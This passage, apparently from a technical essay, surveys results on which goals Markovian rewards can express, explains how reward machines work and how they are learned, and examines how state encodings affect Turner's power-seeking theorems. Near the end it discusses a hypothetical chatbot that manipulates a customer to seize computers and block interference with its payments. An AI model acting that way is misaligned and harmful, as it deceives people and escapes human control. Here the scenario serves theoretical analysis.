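For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues compare the set only with its "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. If the optimal policies are all acceptable, the last unacceptable policy in that sequence is on the fringe, so no unacceptable policy can be better than every fringe policy. The program then looks for the reward with the largest margin between the acceptable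 policies and the fringe. In the heating example, the fringe consists of "both on" and "both off", and the identity above makes the margin zero, so the program outputs that no such reward exists.

The running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. But the input includes Alice's list of policies or comparisons, which can be enormous. Ten states with three actions each already allow 59,049 policies. The method also needs rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues show that finding a suitable reward for an ordering of policies is NP-hard if only finitely many reward values are available, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist for that case.

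They used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. In each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a Markovian reward could capture. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. They then varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the sets and how much the policies in a set differed.

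In nearly every setting, rewards could capture only some of the sets. The fraction fell as the sets got larger and especially as the policies in them differed more. The grid example shows why. If two acceptable policies disagree in three states that the agent visits under either one, a reward that makes both policies optimal also makes all eight combinations of their choices optimal, and Alice wanted only two of them. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. A random set of policies is also a poor model of a human request, so the fractions don't measure how often a real designer would run into the limit.

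### What a goal must be like for reward to express it

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) investigate exactly when the hypothesis is true. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite action-observation histories, rather than as a set of policies. A designer can hold such a preference before knowing anything about the environment. One policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, the designer always prefers the histories produced by the first.

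They start from four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to characterise rational choice under uncertainty. Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are distributions over histories, and $pA+(1-p)C$ means drawing the history from $A$ with probability $p$ and from $C$ otherwise.

- **Completeness.** For any $A$ and $B$, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent. "I can't compare these" is not an allowed answer.
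- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $C$, likes $A$ at least as much as $C$. This rules out cycles.
- **Independence.** The designer prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when they prefer $pA+(1-p)C$ to $pB+(1-p)C$. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
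- **Continuity.** If $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, there is some probability $p$ at which the designer is indifferent between $B$ and $pA+(1-p)C$. So no outcome can be so bad that every risk of it, however small, is unacceptable.

Each condition excludes some goals that people might hold. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt completeness in particular, because it isn't obvious that a walk on the beach and a breakfast can be valued on a common scale. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that if continuity is dropped, while the other conditions hold and the discount factor is fixed, the reward becomes a list of numbers compared in order of priority. A designer could then rank policies by safety and use speed only to choose between equally safe ones.

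Together the four conditions guarantee a utility function $u$ over histories whose average value matches the designer's preferences. This makes the reward hypothesis true if the reward can depend on the past, because the designer can set the reward for each transition $t$ that follows history $h$ to the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, only to make the reward Markovian.

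Suppose that a transition $t$ happens and then the future is either $A$ or $B$. The fifth condition is that

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on $t$. Bowling and colleagues write it without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries, but the content is the same. What has just happened can shrink the difference between two futures by a fixed factor, but it can't change which is better. If $B$ is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes

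$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A), \qquad r(t)=u(t),$$

which is an ordinary discounted return with a Markovian reward $r$. The implication also runs the other way, so the five conditions are exactly what it takes.

The coffee robot violates the fifth condition. With the earlier reward of 1 and penalty of 0.3 per cup, delivering scores 0.7 more than waiting after a step in which someone asks for coffee, and 0.3 less after a step in which nobody asks. Let $d$ be the difference between delivering and waiting when nothing has come before. The condition requires 0.7 and −0.3 to each equal $d$ times some nonnegative factor, which is impossible because they have opposite signs. The heating task fails in the same way, because whether heating the second room is better or worse depends on the first.

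The discount depends on the transition because a single discount factor would rule out some reasonable goals. A factor of 0 can mark the end of an episode, after which rewards no longer count. A factor of 1 throughout gives total reward, which also covers average reward, and a constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounting. The designer's preferences therefore determine the kind of objective as well as the reward.

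Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a closely related result a year earlier, for preferences over trajectories in a Markovian environment. They began with the same four conditions and added increasingly strong restrictions. In the table, $\tau$ is whatever follows the transition $t$.

| Added condition | What it demands | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | Any number for each trajectory |
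| Memorylessness | The past never changes which future is better | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$ |
| Additivity | The past also never changes how much better it is | $r(t) + u(\tau)$ |
| Path-obliviousness | Between a given start and finish, the route makes no difference | $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ |

The multiplier $m(t)$ has the same role as Bowling and colleagues' $\gamma(t)$, except that it can be larger than 1. Path-obliviousness is the condition for a goal that is purely about world states. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's examples, chess and tennis are about the final result, while in gymnastics and figure skating the whole performance counts. Path-obliviousness is the most restrictive condition in the table, so goals about world states in this strict sense are a special case even among those that Markovian rewards can express.

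### Trade-offs, risk and what might have happened

Bowling and colleagues' conditions are exact but hard to apply to a particular task. Skalse and Abate take three familiar kinds of task and work out when a Markovian reward can express them. They require that the reward rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. A reward that only identifies the best policy may rank all the policies that training does find incorrectly.

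A Markovian reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a unit of X and a unit of Y, and the designer wants the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible. The best outcome is one of each. With weights $w_X$ and $w_Y$ and no discounting, two X's are worth $2w_X$, two Y's are worth $2w_Y$, and one of each is worth $w_X+w_Y$. This is the average of the other two values, so one of each can tie with the other outcomes but never beat them both.

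State-based rewards also can't express some goals with hard constraints, and Bowling and colleagues trace some of these failures to the independence axiom. It says that mixing each of two plans with the same third plan, in the same proportion, can't change which is better. Suppose a designer wants the most profit among plans whose average safety score isn't negative. Plan A has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0. Plan B has a profit of 10 and a safety score of −1, so it isn't allowed and A is better. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether to replace either plan with plan C, which has no profit and a safety score of +1. The toss with A averages a profit of 0.5, and the toss with B averages a profit of 5 and a safety score of 0. Both are allowed, so the toss with B is better, which violates independence.

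A risk-averse designer might prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward has a return that is such a function of another Markovian reward's return. If two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, one return must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A flattened return is not such a copy, because the value of the next unit depends on how much the agent already has.

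Bowling and colleagues give an example in which penalising variance changes the best policy. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives the highest average total, 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the designer subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance from the average total, the second policy is better, and it requires remembering the first reward.

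The proof covers all trajectories, including ones the environment makes impossible, so the result is weaker than it looks for a designer who knows the environment well. In the single choice between a sure 5 and a 50% chance of 11, the designer can set the reward to the square root of the prize, which makes the sure option worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate accept that such tricks work where the possible trajectories form a tree, but object that they require detailed knowledge of the environment and fail when it changes.

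Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever going back. In any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them, so an ordinary reward is enough. But the list can change between environments, since a door that locks behind a robot in one building may stay open in another. No single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't depend on what is possible.

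Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with a task that doesn't involve possibility. The task has two states, and the agent should press the first button in one and the second button in the other. In one environment, the first button keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other state, and in another environment these effects are reversed. Each environment has a reward over states that makes this behaviour optimal, but the two rewards have to favour opposite states. The example works only if rewards ignore actions, since a designer could otherwise reward the button presses directly.

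Agents may still be able to learn such tasks. Researchers have written special algorithms for handling priorities between objectives, constraints and risk. For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate sketch, but have not tested, a method in which the agent also learns how well it could achieve certain side goals, such as getting back to the start, and the reward takes those estimates as inputs.

### What follows for designers and for agents

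Abel and Ho now describe a reward function as notation whose meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two quite different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. On this view, Markovian reward is one of many languages for expressing goals. Abel and Ho list others that can express more, including constraints, average reward and temporal logic, and treat the choice as a trade-off between what a language can express and how easy it is to compute with. This seems a better reading of these theorems than treating them as a refutation of the reward hypothesis, since most of the failures disappear once the state records a little more or the reward can depend on the past.

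The theorems limit what a designer can ask for with a Markovian reward, given a particular description of the state. They also show that the goals Turner and colleagues counted, reward functions over states, leave out ordinary requests such as heating exactly one room.

But these results only compare the designer's ranking of policies with the reward's, and Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the effect of reward on the learning process. If Alice settles for a reward that makes all four heating policies equally good, the theorem doesn't predict which one Bob will learn, or why. An agent with a memory could learn a rule about the past from a reward that doesn't depend on the past, as long as the rule scores well in training. Conversely, an agent trained on a carefully built history-dependent reward could end up caring only about the final state of the rooms.

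## How do reward machines turn history into state?

One extra bit was enough to make the coffee robot's reward Markovian. Deciding what to remember is harder in longer tasks. Thiébaux and colleagues imagine a care robot rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The robot's state has to include the time since the last pill, but not the rooms it has visited since then. Reward machines, which track the relevant history, grew out of earlier work on planning.

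### Rewards written in temporal logic

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's algorithm for enlarging an MDP takes as input formulas in a temporal logic of the past, which adds two operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Previously *f*" is true if *f* was true one step ago. "*f* since *g*" is true if *g* was true at some point and *f* has been true ever since.

A program can check such formulas without storing the whole history. In the earlier example, the system earns a reward only the first time it is on. "The system has been on at some point" is true now if the system is on now or if the same sentence was true one step ago, so the program needs to store only one bit. Adding that bit to the two original states gives four: off before the first success, on for the first time, off afterwards and on afterwards. Only "on for the first time" earns a reward, so the reward depends only on the present state.

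The enlarged MDP is equivalent to the original problem because each enlarged state corresponds to one original state, with the same actions and transition probabilities, and every run earns the same rewards in both. An optimal policy for the enlarged MDP therefore translates into an optimal history-dependent policy for the original problem.

There are many equivalent MDPs, and finding a small one takes work. The 1996 method used a lot of computation to find the smallest, because dynamic programming has to list every state. A year later, the same three researchers published a quick but crude translation for planners that can ignore irrelevant variables. Thiébaux and colleagues instead built the enlarged states during the search for a policy, so the planner only handles states that the search reaches. All these methods need a full model of the environment, including every transition probability,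 which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks.

### What a reward machine consists of

A person usually writes the reward function, but the agent may not know how the environment works. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, argue that there is little reason to hide the reward function from the agent. They write it as a finite automaton and give the agent access to it.

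The designer first chooses a set $P$ of events that matter for the task, such as "at the coffee machine". A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ then returns the set of events that occur on each step. The reward machine itself has

- a finite set of machine states $U$, with a starting state $u_0$ and possibly some terminal states that end the task;
- a transition rule $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, which gives the next machine state when the machine is in $u$ and the events $\sigma$ occur;
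- a reward rule $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$, which gives the reward for that step.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a *simple* reward machine. In the general version, each machine state has a reward function over $(s,a,s')$ instead of a number for each set of events. This lets a designer, for example, penalize a robot for the force it uses. A general machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward.

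Their running example is an office laid out as a grid. Some squares have coffee, one is the office where the agent should deliver it, and some have decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. The machine needs two states besides the terminal one:

| Machine state | Events on this step | Next machine state | Reward |
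|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no coffee yet | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_0$ | anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$: has coffee | office, and no decoration | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_1$ | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

Suppose the agent passes through the office, then finds coffee, then returns to the office. On the agent's first visit to the office, the machine is in $u_0$, so it stays there and the reward is 0. When the agent reaches the coffee, the machine moves to $u_1$, and the reward is again 0. On the second visit to the office, the machine is in $u_1$, so the reward is 1 and the task ends. The agent may have entered the office from the same square with the same action both times, but the rewards differ because the machine was in different states.

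With a simple reward machine, two runs that produce the same sequence of events earn the same rewards, even if they differ in other ways. Cold coffee earns the same reward as hot coffee unless the designer adds an event to distinguish them. The goal domain of the reward therefore depends on the labelling function's input. If the function reads the agent's true position, the reward is a function of the history of world states. If it reads camera images, the reward is a function of the observation history, and a picture of a coffee machine might be enough to move the reward machine to $u_1$.

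### Pairing the machine with the environment

A product state $(s,u)$ pairs an environment state with a machine state. Product states form an MDP of their own, with transition probabilities

$$p'\big((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } u'=\delta_u\big(u,L(s,a,s')\big),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and reward $\delta_r(u,L(s,a,s'))$. The environment moves as it did before, and the machine then moves in the only way its rule allows. Both the next product state and the reward depend only on the current product state, the action and where the environment goes next, so the reward is Markovian again.

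Ordinary learning algorithms therefore work. Q-learning, one of the simplest, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action a little towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a reward machine, the table has an entry for each pair of product state and action, and the algorithm is otherwise unchanged.

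An agent stands in the middle of a three-square corridor, with coffee on the left square and the office on the right. It gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office, and $\gamma=0.9$. If it has coffee, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.81. If it has no coffee, going left is worth 0.81, because the reward comes on the third step, and going right is worth only about 0.66, because the agent has to come back for the coffee. The best action on the middle square therefore depends on the machine state, which records whether the agent has coffee. A table without machine states has only one entry for "middle, right", which blends 1 with 0.66.

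The agent needs access to the machine's state, not only to its rewards. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested this on a grid where an agent had to visit four letters in order and failed if it visited one too early. Moving onto the letter C is correct after visiting A and B, but ends the attempt before then. Over 1,000 episodes, agents that received the state of the program tracking their progress learned the task, while agents that received only the program's rewards did not learn it reliably.

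The policy takes the machine state as an input, so the machine and its event detectors have to keep running after training. The agent's memory of the task is then stored outside its learned policy, in a program that a person can read.

### One real step, several training examples

With product states, a machine with ten states makes the table ten times as large, and plain Q-learning fills in each part separately. In the corridor, an agent that walks to the office without coffee learns that this earns no reward in $u_0$, but nothing about what to do once it has coffee.

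Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this waste with *counterfactual experiences*. After each real step, the algorithm goes through every machine state $\bar u$ and works out what would have happened if the machine had been in that state. It can do so exactly, because it has the machine's rules. One step from $s$ to $s'$ therefore gives a training example for every $\bar u$ in $U$:

$$\big(s,\bar u\big),\; a,\; \delta_r\big(\bar u,L(s,a,s')\big),\; \big(s',\delta_u(\bar u,L(s,a,s'))\big).$$

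In the corridor, the walk to the office without coffee now also produces the example "middle, has coffee, go right, reward 1, end", so the agent learns how to deliver coffee before it has ever picked any up.

Q-learning with these extra examples still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the machine state, so $s'$ is as fair a sample for $\bar u$ as for the machine's real state. Q-learning can also learn from steps that its current policy didn't choose, so the standard convergence proof applies unchanged. The theorem covers only learners that keep a separate table entry for each state and action, which excludes neural networks, and it gives no guarantee about how fast they learn.

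In the experiments, the method usually learned in far fewer environment steps than plain learning on product states. The largest gap came on a simulated running robot with six joints, which earned a reward for each lap between two points. With counterfactual experiences, it averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps by the end of training. The plain learner was no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

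The method helps only if the agent sometimes makes progress on one stage of a task while working on another. Toro Icarte and colleagues also designed a task without that property, in which the same robot had to pass five markers in a line and earned the large reward only at the last one. Counterfactual experiences gave unreliable results on this task, because relabelling a step rarely turned it into one that earned the large reward.

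The extra examples also take time to process. On ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, the algorithm with counterfactual experiences updated its estimates for every machine state of every task, so a training run took 49 minutes, compared with 1.3 minutes without them. The extra computation is worthwhile if steps in the environment are hard to collect, as they are on a physical robot.

Counterfactual experiences can also affect which policies an agent finds. Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used a grid of 25 squares with two buttons, A and B, that the agent presses by stepping on them. One reward machine gives a reward for the sequence A-B-B and another for B-A-A, and the agent receives the two rewards separately. The agent has to find all the best trade-offs, which are the policies that no other policy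 can beat on one reward without doing worse on the other.

In one version of the task, A-B-B paid only once while B-A-A paid every time. The best policies differ in how many times they complete B-A-A before switching to A-B-B. Aronis and colleagues trained each learner for 50,000 steps on each of 30 random seeds. The learner with counterfactual experiences recovered all the trade-offs that a planner with a complete model had computed beforehand. The learner without them found only a couple. It settled early on a policy that collected the A-B-B reward quickly, and its estimates for the alternatives always lagged behind. The two learners' summary scores were still close, because the trade-offs lie near one another. When completing A-B-B ended the episode, both learners found the whole set, but the one with counterfactual experiences found it sooner.

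### Rewards for partial progress

In the office task, the agent earns nothing until it delivers the coffee, so it may explore for a long time before it receives any reward. Since the reward machine already divides the task into stages, one remedy is to reward the agent for moving from one stage to the next. This can change the best policy, depending on how the designer assigns these rewards.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each lower-level policy gets a bonus for causing its transition. This often speeds up learning, but it can also settle on a worse solution. Suppose the agent must bring coffee to an office five steps to the east, and there is coffee two steps to the west and three steps to the east. Getting the eastern coffee completes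 the task in five steps, while getting the western coffee takes nine. But with a bonus of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the "get coffee" policy values the western coffee at 0.9 and the eastern coffee at 0.81, so it goes west. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it chooses only whether to get coffee, not where.

The same thing happened with the running robot. The hierarchical learner ran at full speed to each turning point, overshot it and had to slow down and turn back, averaging about 6 laps. The learner with counterfactual experiences braked before the turn and averaged 9. On the task with five markers, where running at full speed to each marker is close to the best plan, the hierarchical learner did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps.

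Another method, *reward shaping*, adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. It gives each machine state $u$ a number $\Phi(u)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$ to the reward whenever the machine goes from $u$ to $u'$ (or stays put, with $u'=u$). Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(u_0)$, which is the same for every policy.

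For the office task with $\gamma=0.9$, Toro Icarte and colleagues' procedure sets the potentials to −0.9 for $u_0$, −1 for $u_1$ and 0 for the end. The agent then earns 0.09 for each uneventful step before it has coffee and 0.1 for each one afterwards. It also earns 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee, but this is no better than wandering for ever without coffee, which also earns $0.09/(1-0.9)=0.9$ in total. An agent that delivers the coffee earns 0.9 plus the discounted reward for the delivery. In the experiments, shaping helped plain Q-learning and counterfactual experiences on grids, but it didn't help in the tasks with continuous movement.

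### What a finite machine cannot remember

A reward machine has finitely many states and can distinguish two histories only if they lead to different states. It can therefore separate histories only by membership in *regular languages*, the sets of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. These languages can express ordered steps, loops, conditions and prohibitions, but not unlimited counting.

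Suppose the agent should be rewarded for seeing the letter A any number of times and then the letter B the same number of times. A reward machine with $n$ states must end up in the same state after two different numbers of A's, $i$ and $j$, because there are $n+1$ possible counts from 0 to $n$. From that state, it gives the same rewards for the same later inputs. If it rewards $i$ A's followed by $i$ B's, it therefore also wrongly rewards $j$ A's followed by $i$ B's.

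*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines. At each step, the automaton can check whether a counter is zero and add to it or subtract from it. To reward some number of A's, then a B, then the same number of C's, it needs only two states besides the terminal one. It counts up on each A, changes state on B, counts down on each C, and gives the reward when the counter reaches zero. The product state includes the counter's value as well as the machine state. With two counters, such an automaton can carry out any computation that a computer can.

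Bester and colleagues keep the number of product states finite by limiting the length of an episode, which also limits how high the counters can go. Under this limit, an ordinary reward machine with a separate state for every count could do the same job, but the counting automaton stays small. In one task, an agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three working states however much mail there is, while the equivalent reward machine grows with the amount of mail and took a complex program to generate.

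Donnelly and colleagues store values as well as counts. They use the Runtime Monitoring Language, which software engineers use to check running programs against a specification. In their test, the agent reads a number $N$ from a square and later has to visit another letter $N$ times. Their agent learned the task for every $N$ from 1 to 10. Agents with counting automata failed whenever $N$ was above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had defined events for only the numbers 1 to 3. For those numbers, a counting automaton with counterfactual experiences learned faster than their method. The comparison therefore measures how much a designer has to write out in advance more than how well the agents learn. If the stored values have no upper limit, there are infinitely many product states and the convergence guarantee no longer holds.

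Rewards can also be noisy. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the price of ore varies from one sale to the next. To represent this, each transition of a stochastic reward machine returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a number. Ordinary Q-learning still works because it already averages over noise, but the noise causes difficulty when the agent also has to learn the machine.

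### Learning the machine from experience

So far the designer has written the machine, but Gaon and Brafman let the agent infer it. Their agent records which sequences of states and actions earned the reward and which did not. It passes both sets to a program that finds an automaton consistent with them. The agent then learns on the product of the environment and that automaton. If the automaton later makes a wrong prediction, the agent learns a new one.

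In one version, Angluin's algorithm L\* selects sequences, and the agent tries to carry them out to see whether they earn the reward. Gaon and Brafman proved that this version eventually finds an optimal policy if a finite automaton can describe the reward and the agent keeps exploring. In experiments, L\* did well when the agent only had to pull levers in the right order, but on a five-by-five grid with unreliable movement, the agent often couldn't carry out the sequences that L\* needed to test. An algorithm that merges similar states in a fixed set of examples did better on some of the grid tasks.

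In some of the grid tasks, an ordinary learner with no memory did better than the agents that learned automata. It had found a fixed route that happened to satisfy the rule without ever requiring different actions in the same state. A history-dependent reward can therefore produce an agent with no memory if a simple, fixed behavior earns the reward in that environment. Gaon and Brafman expect this to be less common in larger environments.

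Noisy rewards make a reward machine harder to infer because the same sequence of events can earn different rewards. An exact learner then either finds no consistent machine or builds an ever larger one to fit the noise. The method for stochastic reward machines accepts a machine if each observed reward lies within a known distance of the machine's average for that transition. It converges to an optimal policy if the noise is too small to hide a real difference between two rewards. In the mining task it learned the best policy, while an earlier method that assumed exact rewards ran out of time. With the noise removed, both did equally well.

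These methods mostly leave the labelling function to the designer. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the events with conditions on the environment's state, such as "$x$ is at least 2 and less than 3". The agent starts with a single-state machine. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the real one, a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that fits all the mismatched runs so far. In one version, the designer supplies only the general form of the conditions, a box with unknown edges, and the solver finds the edges.

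Krug and Neider tested this on an office where a robot had to visit one room, then another, and then return to its starting point, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The agent learned an optimal policy on a grid, and a good but not optimal one when the robot's position was continuous. A standard deep learning agent that received the last 100 states did poorly on such tasks, even though those states should have contained all the history it needed.

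The learned machines don't always match the designer's. On the grid, one had one fewer state than the designer's but gave the same rewards on every possible run, because the episode ended before the difference could affect the reward. Reward data can't distinguish between machines that give the same rewards on every run the agent can experience.

### Where reward machines are in use

Toro Icarte and colleagues list applications in planning, teams of agents, tasks where the agent can't observe everything, and robotics, where examples include four-legged walking and camera-guided manipulation. Most of the experiments described above used small grids or simple simulated bodies, and Aronis and colleagues say they still have to test whether their gains carry over to larger problems that need neural networks.

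Reward machines need event labels, which is a practical obstacle. Standard training environments return a state and a reward but no events, so someone has to write a labelling function for each new environment and often for each new task. The convergence results also assume that this function never makes a mistake. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for many real problems, and say it is unclear what state the machine should move to if an event detector might have failed.

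Reward machines also need a task that somebody can write down as events and rules. In another common approach, a program learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of an agent's attempts, so there is no written rule to turn into an automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with a person drawing the stages of a task and the agent learning the reward for each stage from demonstrations. They also note that a reward machine doesn't protect against a badly chosen reward. If the designer forgets to list the decorations as an event, the agent has no reason to walk around them.

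## Does adding history to the state restore the argument?

Pairing an environment with a reward machine gives another finite MDP, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues cover every finite MDP with the right symmetries. We can count reward functions over the states of this product MDP, but whether the convergence results extend to history-dependent goals depends on which parts of the history the reward machine records.

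### One choice, five memories

In the stop/go example, the screen stays dark after "stop" and shows the agent's two colour presses after "go". If the reward is a random function of the last screen, "go" is best with probability 2/3.

Suppose the designer adds a reward machine that records the first colour to appear on the screen. "Go" now leads to four final product states, because the last screen and the recorded colour can each be red or blue. After "stop", no colour ever appears, so the machine stays in its starting state and there is only one final product state. If each of the five states gets an independent random reward, "go" is best with probability 4/5.

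Goals over observation histories give the same probability with two presses, because the first and last colours are then the whole history. With ten presses, the probability rises almost to 1 for goals over full observation histories, but stays at 4/5 for goals over product states because the machine still allows only four final product states after "go". A small memory therefore limits how strong the preference for "go" can become.

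If the machine reads the buttons instead of the screen, and records both colour presses whether or not the screen is on, "stop" leads to four final product states, all dark but each with a different record. "Go" also leads to four, so the preference for "go" disappears. If the record starts only when the screen goes dark, as it might in a fault log, the preference reverses and "go" is best only one time in three.

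| What the machine remembers | Final states after "stop" | Final states after "go" | Chance that "go" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| First colour on the screen | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| First colour press, screen on or off | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Both colour presses, screen on or off | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Both colour presses, only if the screen is dark | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |

Every row has the same buttons and screens, and any particular agent behaves the same way in each. If an agent's goal concerns only the last screen, the extra memory doesn't change which button it should press. The memory changes only which goals the count includes, so someone who counted only goals about the last screen would get 2/3 in every row.

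So the designer's labels determine both what the machine can notice and which outcomes count as different. Working with final outcomes instead of states doesn't avoid the problem. Tarsney remarks that absolute power over outcomes is arguably impossible if they are divided finely enough.

### A state that contains every action

The extreme case is a state that records everything the agent has done so far. Each step adds to the record, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and the possible futures form a tree. If $k$ actions are available at every step of an $n$-step task, each first action leads to $k^{n-1}$ final states. If a reward function favours one first action over another, swapping the rewards at matching positions in their two branches gives a reward function that favours the other. The same number of reward functions therefore favour each first action, whatever the actions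 do in the world.

Making the state contain "the entire past" thus gives opposite results depending on whether the past includes the agent's actions. Each version makes rewards that depend on its kind of history Markovian, so the requirement that rewards be Markovian gives no reason to prefer either.

The tree argument also assumes that the agent still has $k$ actions after "stop", and that the state records them. But a robot without power takes no actions. If the record ends when the robot switches off, "stop" again leads to a single final state and the preference for "go" returns. The preference vanishes only if the agent keeps acting after shutdown but its actions have no effect.

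### Is the state a fact or a choice?

An online commenter called Ofer raised this difficulty with Turner, using the example of a student who records every action in a blog that no one reads. The blog makes no difference to what the student can achieve, but if the state includes it, the possible futures form a tree and no action leaves the student with more power than any other.

Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions, but rejects this in *MDPs are not subjective*. Engineers who train an agent have to decide how to encode what it sees and which signals it can send. Those encodings, together with the workings of the task, determine the MDP. For example, the claim that Pac-Man's game-over screen is five googolplex different states can be tested against the encoding, and it is false because no reward function over the game's actual screens could tell those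 states apart. Turner agrees that if it were true, most reward functions would favour dying at once.

In the discussion under *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a version of the same post, another commenter replied that this only moves the subjectivity to the choice of encoding. One could encode Pac-Man with just three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Going left and going right would then each lead to one final state. The commenter thought this encoding was too crude for a competent player, and that including the unread blog was needlessly complicated. Sensible encodings in between, the commenter thought, would mostly agree. Turner answered that the encoding need not be unique. To make a prediction, one takes the encodings engineers might really use, decides which reward functions they might specify under each,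 and applies the theorems. Turner found it plausible, but didn't claim, that the choice of encoding would matter little in practice.

Ofer's other example is a sales chatbot whose state is all the text in the conversation. Suppose it sends six messages, choosing each from 1,000 possibilities, and the customer gives predictable replies but leaves if the first message is rude. If the state keeps recording messages after the customer leaves, a rude opening leads to $1{,}000^5$ final states, as many as a polite one. If the record stops when the customer leaves, a rude opening leads to just one. Turner accepted that when the recording continues, most goals give the chatbot no reason to keep the customer, and saw no problem with that.

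Ofer then described a chatbot that is rewarded for the money a customer pays, in a world as complicated as the real one, where the state records the position of every atom. The chatbot's messages appear in the world by magic, so nobody can silence it. Taking over the world looks useful here, because the best policy might be to send a message that manipulates the customer, and through the customer to seize computers and stop anyone from interfering with the payments. Turner replied that this concerns a single reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Nothing that happens in this world can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to send text. The environment therefore has the same structure as a program that writes one string after another into a list, and it would be absurd to say that most goals favour particular strings.

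Ofer objected that nobody will build agents with goals drawn evenly from all possible reward functions. A sensible count would give more weight to likely goals, perhaps those with short descriptions. One can also add a record of actions to any environment without affecting anything else in it, so it makes little sense for this to refute the claim that survival and resources are useful. Turner replied that such a record is unphysical if it keeps growing after the agent has been destroyed, whereas a security camera would show nothing more of the agent's choices. Ofer suggested instead imagining a robot locked in a small box, where it can still move but can't affect anything outside.

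Turner is right that the fraction of reward functions favouring an action is a fact once the encodings are fixed. But this fraction doesn't predict what agents will do, because adding Ofer's unread record changes it without changing what any agent with a given goal would do. Turner conceded much of this, saying that the goals people want to give agents are highly structured, so we should still expect convergence in practice. That expectation rests on the structure of the goals, which the count over unrestricted histories leaves out.

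### Dreamland

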